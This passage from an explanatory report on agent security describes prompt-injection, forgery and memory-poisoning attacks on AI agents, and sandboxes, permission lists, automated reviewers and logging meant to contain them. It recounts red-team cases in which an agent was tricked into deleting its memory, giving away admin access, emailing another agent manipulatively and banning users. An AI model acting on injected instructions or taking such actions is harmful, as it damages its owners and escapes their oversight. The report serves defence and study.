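Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 with far fewer leaks, so a useful assistant doesn't have to leak as much as GPT-5 did. All seven models tested are now outdated.

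Often the assistant was right to share something but gave too much detail. An estate agent may need to know that a family wants a guest room, but not who visits or how often. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 shared unnecessary detail in 94% of attempts and information irrelevant to insurance in 58%.

### Strong agents with weaker helpers

Coding agents often delegate searches to cheaper models. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) examined what happens in current products when those models read forged files. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5, and in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra.

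The agents answered questions about 180 invented facts. Their files included the genuine record of each fact and at least one forgery. Each forgery had two clues that it was fake: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a line that every genuine record had. The table shows how often the agents' final answer matched a forgery.

| Product and forgery | Main agent reads the files | Weaker model works alone | Main agent uses the weaker model | Main agent uses an equally strong helper |
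|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a note by a supposed archivist | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, a note by a supposed archivist | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |

Helpers as strong as the main agent caused almost no errors, so delegation itself wasn't the problem. But the main agents could be fooled even when they read the files themselves. When a forged notice simply stated that the record had been corrected, Opus 5 believed it 17% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 96% of the time. With both clues removed, they almost always believed it. A strong main agent therefore helps only if the forgery contains a clue and the clue reaches that agent.

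In the test with five forged documents, Opus 5 noted the missing line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. When it relied on Haiku 4.5's reports, they mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left the problem out.

Supplying the original evidence worked much better. In a simulated chain, an attacker deceived one model, which reported its conclusion to a second. The second model repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When it also received the original record, it made no errors in 780 cases.

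Warning a checker that the files might be unreliable also helped, reducing errors from 15 to 1 in a test with 40 cases. But a similar warning in Zhan and colleagues' tests greatly reduced the number of clean tasks that agents completed.

### Two cases from *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord, then let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Two of the attacks targeted Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5.

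In the first, a researcher asked Ash for sensitive information, and Ash referred him to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed the trick because the account still had the researcher's user ID. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It deleted the files containing its memory and settings, and let him reassign administrative access.

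In the second attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He added "holidays" with their own rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to try to make other agents shut down. When someone reminded Ash to check the constitution, it sent another agent a manipulative email. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with other agents without being asked.

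These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. An agent that ignored all its peers would miss such warnings.

### Checking who sent a message

Authentication would have prevented the attack with the changed name. It gives each agent or person an account ID or cryptographic key that others can't copy. The sender's software signs the message, and the receiver's software checks the signature and looks up what the sender may request before the model reads the text. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, though other services may have no reliable equivalent.

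Signatures also expose changes made to messages in transit. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes an attack that makes such changes by intercepting messages between agents, without compromising any of the agents.

But a hijacked helper can sign a false report with its own valid key. An authenticated agent can also cause harm without reporting anything false. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), several attacks by malicious agents significantly increased the time and tokens a task used.

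### Authority that can only shrink

When an agent delegates work, it should pass on no more authority than it has and no more than the job needs:

helper's authority = sender's authority ∩ authority needed for the job

The symbol ∩ means the helper gets only what is in both sets. Suppose an employee lets the accounts assistant pay registered suppliers up to $5,000 in total. The assistant asks a payment agent to pay the paper supplier $840 and gives it a ticket valid for one payment of up to $840 to that supplier. The ticket is like the capabilities in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem. The helper that reads the mailbox gets no payment authority, so it has none to pass on.

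This rule would also have blocked the malware in Lupinacci and colleagues' last test. The agent that read the document had no authority to use a terminal, so the second agent's software could have rejected its request, even though the second agent had a terminal.

The software also has to divide spending limits instead of copying them. If the assistant gives each of five helpers its own full $5,000 limit, the helpers can spend $25,000 in total. A correct ticket also doesn't show that a payment is justified. If the invoice was for $480 and the helper reported $840, the payment agent would overpay without exceeding its authority.

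### Structured messages and filters

A free-text report can include a claim that the supplier has changed banks or that payment is urgent. The mailbox helper could instead send only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, which leaves no field for such claims. Software can then check that the supplier is in the ledger and that the amount is below the limit. An attacker can still put a false value in a permitted field.

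Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, combined structured messages with a filter for personal data. For travel planning, their system works as follows:

1. A model converts each message from the provider's agent into fields from a fixed list, such as the room type and the price per night.
2. Ordinary software removes any field or value the list doesn't allow.
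3. The software replaces names with identifiers such as "hotel_3", so an attacker can't hide an instruction in a hotel's name. It restores the names in replies to the provider.
4. A separate filter simplifies the user's data before the assistant sees it. For example, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area". This filter never sees the provider's messages, so the provider can't manipulate it.

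The last step follows contextual integrity, because the amount of detail depends on the task. The table shows how GPT-5 performed on ConVerse's travel tasks, with results from the privacy tests in the last column.

| Filters | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Personal data only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
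| Incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

Across all three subject areas, the two filters together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%. There was almost no loss of utility, probably because booking a trip requires only a limited range of information.

Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the approach doesn't suit general-purpose tools such as search assistants, which have to read ordinary text. Each subject area needs its own list, with between 112 and 217 fields in their tests. They also used a sample of ConVerse's attacks to write the rules for personal data, so the filter might do worse against unfamiliar attacks. A dishonest provider could still quote a false price, because it would fit the price field.

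A fixed plan can also cover several agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that in one benchmark, no attack succeeded against Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of CaMeL. In another, this version completed on average 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than systems with safeguards applied to each agent separately.

### How an injection gets into memory

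Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which the agent read it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a particular address. In the accounts assistant, the attack could work like this:

1. The assistant reads the email during an ordinary task.
2. At the end of the session, the memory software saves the claim as a user preference.
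3. The note stays unused until an employee asks the assistant to send an invoice.
4. The software retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt.
5. The assistant sends a copy of the invoice to the attacker, and the memory software may save that action as a further note.

By the fifth step, the email may no longer be in the prompt, and the note looks like something the employee once said. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a similar attack, GhostWriter, in which the planted note has no effect until the user makes a common request, such as sending an email.

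Yang and colleagues measured how long such attacks last. They added one hostile passage to a tool result in the first session of a series, then let an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. They ran 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions with each of five memory systems. The table gives results for a basic passage and for passages that another model had refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | Series affected later, basic | Series affected later, refined | Later tasks affected, basic | Later tasks affected, refined |
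|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 45.7% | 71.0% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 38.7% | 66.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 24.7% | 30.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 16.7% | 50.5% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 14.5% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |

At A-MEM's basic rate, one hostile passage would affect about four of the next 20 tasks on average. A company estimating L for an agent with memory should therefore include losses in later sessions. Deleting the agent's sandbox after each task won't prevent those losses if the agent keeps its notes.

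A test that covers only one session can miss most of the danger. With Graphiti, the refined passage succeeded in 4.3% of first sessions but affected later sessions in 30.1% of the series.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held other material. In a test with mixed tasks and about 50 earlier harmless conversations, it affected none of the Letta series and 12.9% to 45.2% of the others. An agent that has worked for months may therefore be harder to attack than a new one.

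*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks on two agents succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Attacks worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively, and existing defences against prompt injection protected the agents only partially.

Attackers have also started exploiting memory outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memory for profit, and a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on a campaign to steal cryptocurrency through software packages.

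### Why notes must keep their labels

When the assistant saves a note based on an outsider's email, the note should keep the email's "untrusted" label. Otherwise, the label is missing in the next session, and an attacker's claim gains trust just by being stored.

Software outside the model has to store and enforce these labels, because a label in the prompt may not be enough. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) found that a stored memory of an attack's earlier success made the attack more likely to succeed again, even when a strong label marked the message as coming from another agent.

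The assistant could still use an untrusted note as information, for example to remember which supplier complained about a late payment. It shouldn't use the note to choose where to send an invoice unless an employee has confirmed the address. The software could keep such notes in variables, as FIDES does with emails, so that they don't make the whole session untrusted.

If someone had approved Ash's constitution before the researcher edited it, labels alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Memory software should save a copy of the approved text instead of a link to it, and require new approval for any change.

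Agents that share one memory need the same protection. In *AEP* (2026), every injection succeeded when agents shared their memory fully. If each agent has its own memory and requests individual notes from the others, software can check the labels on each request.

The software should also record which earlier notes each new note came from. Yang and colleagues found that hostile content spread into new notes in all five memory systems. If the company discovers a hostile email and deletes only the first note based on it, later copies can keep the attack going. The record lets the company find and delete those copies too.

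Memory can also make an agent safer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they had no history of working with the user. In Ash's case, a reliable record of the earlier refusal, stored with the researcher's user ID, might have exposed the false "Chris" in the private channel.

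## How do deployed products change their settings with the environment?

Label tracking has only begun to reach products, and FIDES is still an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework. Coding agents, browser agents and office assistants rely mainly on simpler controls, which limit the addresses an agent can reach, the files it can read and the actions it can take without approval. Developers often change the default settings. For example, Claude Code asked users to approve most actions until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default on several plans.

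### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox restricts a program from outside, so its limits hold even if an attacker has hijacked the model that controls the program. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox in Codex as of June 2026. On a user's computer, Codex can read files, and can edit files and run commands within the project folder. It has no network access by default, and it must ask before it connects to the network or edits anything outside the folder. Users can also block Codex from reading particular files, such as those containing passwords.

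Codex keeps its settings folder read-only, even inside a project the agent may edit, because a hijacked agent could otherwise loosen its restrictions by changing a file there. For folders without version control, which records changes so that people can undo them, OpenAI recommends a mode in which the agent can't edit anything without approval.

The cloud version of Codex begins with a setup phase, when scripts can use the network and secret keys to install the software a project needs. Codex then removes the keys and, by default, cuts off the network before the model starts work. A prompt injection in the project's README therefore can't make the agent reveal the keys, though a malicious package that runs during setup might still steal them.

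Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a similar change in Claude Code. At launch, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to edit a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allows edits within the project folder and blocks the network by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. However, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools and any connected MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer, so Anthropic recommends reviewing these limits before relying on the sandbox. To restrict everything, a user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

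The right kind of sandbox also depends on the user. Many developers can judge whether a shell command is dangerous, but few people in a finance office can. Anthropic therefore runs code from Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer.

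### Lists of permitted addresses

A sandbox with no network access is often too strict, because a coding agent may need to download a package or look something up. Codex users can limit commands to a list of permitted domains by turning on both network access and the feature that enforces the list. If they turn on only network access, commands can connect to any address. When the list is enforced, a rule that blocks a domain overrides one that permits it. Codex also blocks private network addresses by default, even if a listed domain resolves to one, which makes it harder for an attacker to use a coding agent to get into the company network.

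Codex's search tool works separately. By default, it returns pages from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. An attacker can't change a page as the agent reads it, but the stored copy may already contain an injection.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the stricter Codex settings it uses for its own staff. Staff can't switch off the sandbox, and web search is limited to stored pages. Codex may connect to expected domains and needs approval for unfamiliar ones, but it can't connect to Pastebin, a site for sharing text.

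An attacker can still use a permitted address to get data out, as happened with the expired domain in ForcedLeak. Claude Cowork had a related flaw, even though the domain belonged to Anthropic. The agent had to reach Anthropic's servers to work. An outsider showed that a hostile file could give the agent a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account and make it upload the user's files there. The network filter let the files through because the domain was permitted. Anthropic now rejects any request that doesn't use the key issued for that session.

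Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting everything the agent can do there. For example, an accounts assistant allowed to contact its company's bank shouldn't be able to log in to other customers' accounts there.

Limiting which files an agent can read and which addresses it can reach also helps when the hostile instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run. The prompt mixed routine steps with a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Ranking sources by trust would have done little to prevent this, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials or the address would have stopped the theft.

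### Approval fatigue

When a sandbox doesn't cover an action, products have traditionally asked the user to approve it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual commands.

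Anthropic also tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The study didn't measure how many testers approved the command without reading it, and some may have read it and misjudged it. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Still, if an employee reviewed the accounts assistant's payments as poorly as the testers reviewed commands, approval would reduce the expected loss from forged payments by only about 14%.

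Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had almost equally broad rules for programs such as Python, since a Python script can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of staff had likewise allowed every command beginning with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

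### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call before it runs. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

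Auto mode partly accounts for the environment. Its classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because uploading code to a team's private repository may be routine but uploading it to a public one could be a leak. The classifier also sets aside users' broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the check.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 and left it optional for Enterprise customers at first. In late October, it announced the same default for most other Claude apps on those three plans.

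In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

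Auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands. If those misses were independent, an attacker who tried six dangerous commands would have about an even chance of getting one through. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the Codex sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

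| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved them | 713 |
| Auto-review rejected them, and the agent found a safer method | 4 |
| Auto-review rejected them, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, 720 of these actions would have interrupted someone. The sandbox therefore prevented 93% of the possible interruptions, and the reviewer prevented nearly all the rest.

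Auto-review rejected 99.3% of simulated injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It rejected 90.2% when the tests also included deleting and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses minor. They also found cases where an attacker could mislead the reviewer. Harmful actions inside the sandbox are never sent to it for review.

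In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

### Limits on websites

In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy prevents one site's pages from reading or changing another's, even when both are open. A browser agent can weaken this protection because it may read both pages and carry information between them.

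Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. They carried out a complete data theft between two test sites with ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for such a theft if an injection succeeded. In these products, the separation between websites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer but could do less.

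Google's design for Chrome tries to restore some of the separation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how it handles each step:

1. The planning model reads the current page and proposes an action.
2. If the action involves a new site, a separate check decides whether that site is relevant to the user's task. This check doesn't see any untrusted web content.
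3. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, and it can veto the action.
4. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message.

The full design keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. The accounts assistant might read a supplier's website but act only on the bank's. Chrome would also hide advertisements from unrelated sites, so the agent couldn't read injections in them. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

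Like AgentVisor's auditor, the critic never reads the page itself, so it can't notice that an account number there is false.

Companies can narrow the limits further. As of May 2026, Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that let administrators allow or block the agent on particular sites. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) adds that a paid version of Chrome holds agents, as well as employees, to a company's rules against sharing sensitive data. Chrome's history also marks background pages that the agent opened.

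In August 2026, Anthropic's Chrome extension was on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans, and Anthropic advised companies to start with a short list of permitted sites. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the agent asks before it opens financial sites but otherwise approves most of its own actions by default in the new side panel. The same document strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts with sensitive company data, which would rule out much of the accounts assistant's job.

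### Links and Lockdown Mode

An agent can leak private data through a web address, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Limiting the agent to well-known sites doesn't fully prevent this, since some of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checking the exact address against an index of public web addresses, which OpenAI compiles without access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. An address that ends in a company's private account number is unlikely to be listed, so the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. In some cases, OpenAI also shows the user exactly what information the agent is about to send.

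This check doesn't show that a page is honest, only that its address probably contains no secrets.

Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's connections more severely. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), extended it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. As of early December, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these main restrictions:

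- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages.
- Agent mode and deep research are off.
- ChatGPT can't download files or retrieve images from the web.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.

In the expected-loss rule, Lockdown Mode reduces L and leaves p and s mostly unchanged. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that makes ChatGPT give a wrong answer, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect Codex's network access.

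Data could still leak through connected apps. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, and against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see. For example, a comment posted in a public repository could contain private data. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can still supply the data that an attacker wants to steal.

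### Company assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot can use only data that the employee using it is authorised to see, according to Microsoft's security overview. A hijack could therefore do more damage if that employee is an executive, or if colleagues have shared confidential files too widely.

Microsoft is also testing a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from using email from outside the company. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes the preview, available in July. Microsoft plans a general release in late January 2027. The setting would have kept the EchoLeak email out of Copilot's prompt, but it would also hide every supplier's invoice from the accounts assistant. Administrators can limit it to the user accounts that attackers are most likely to target.

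The setting identifies outside email crudely, by the sender's domain. It treats email from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 system as external, and would presumably accept a message from a colleague's stolen account as internal. The block also applies to old messages, so Copilot may answer the same question differently once it is turned on.

Another preview feature limits what Copilot sends out. If an employee's prompt contains sensitive data, such as a credit card number, Microsoft can block Copilot from using web search but still let it answer from company data. Because the rule checks the prompt, it seems better suited to catching employees' mistakes than to stopping an injection in a document that Copilot reads later.

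Companies can build their own agents in Copilot Studio, where the defaults are more open. Any employee who builds agents can use every connector, which links an agent to an outside service or data source, until an administrator restricts or blocks it. Existing agents that break a new policy stop working or can't be published. Administrators can also block publishing channels such as WhatsApp and Facebook, which would reduce the number of strangers who can write to an agent.

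This is the reverse of Codex, which has no network access unless the user adds it. Open defaults make it easier to build a useful agent, but they also let an employee create the lethal trifecta without noticing, by connecting one agent to a public mailbox, private records and an outside service.

### Logging

Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export records of what happened there. These records arrive after the event, so they don't replace live monitoring. An ordinary log may also show a theft as a successful, authorised request, with no sign that a hostile document prompted it.

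Codex doesn't export activity logs by default. OpenAI turns on log export for its own staff and records users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When security software reports something unusual, an AI system uses these records to help investigators distinguish an attack from a mistake or a normal task. Detailed logs can contain source code and private data, so a company also has to limit who can read them.

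### Five controls in three environments

Government agencies have begun to publish guidance on agents. Anthropic refers companies to a project on agent identity and authorisation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and recommends guidance on adopting agentic AI from six agencies, led by Australia's Cyber Security Centre with its US and UK counterparts. NIST's older zero-trust principles also support matching controls to the environment.

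The table applies five controls to a sandbox, a company network and the open web. Bold type marks the five cells that rest partly on measurement:

- Free action inside a sandbox rests on the 84% fall in permission requests, which measures convenience and not safety.
- Automated review in a company network rests on the study with 1,053 testers, which covered coding commands and not payments.
- The treatment of outside text rests on measured hijack rates in coding, office and web tasks. Those rates show that the danger is real, but not that these exact rules are the best response.

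The other ten cells are judgements, based on product designs and on incidents like the Cowork leak.

| Control | Sandbox | Company network | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Off, or a few listed addresses | Listed internal systems and partners, with approval for new addresses | Sites relevant to the task, with a shorter list of sites where the agent may act |
| Readable secrets | None | None; separate software adds keys to permitted requests | None; a password manager fills in logins |
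| Actions without approval | **Anything that stays inside** | **Actions that pass an automated review**, within fixed limits on payments | Reading and searching, but not purchases or messages |
| Treatment of outside text | **Information only; someone reviews the agent's code before using it elsewhere** | **Information only, even if the company stores it; account numbers come from the ledger** | **Information only; the agent reads it in a session without private data** |
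| Logging | Commands and blocked connections | Every action, who requested it and which inputs the agent had read | Every site and action, marked as the agent's |
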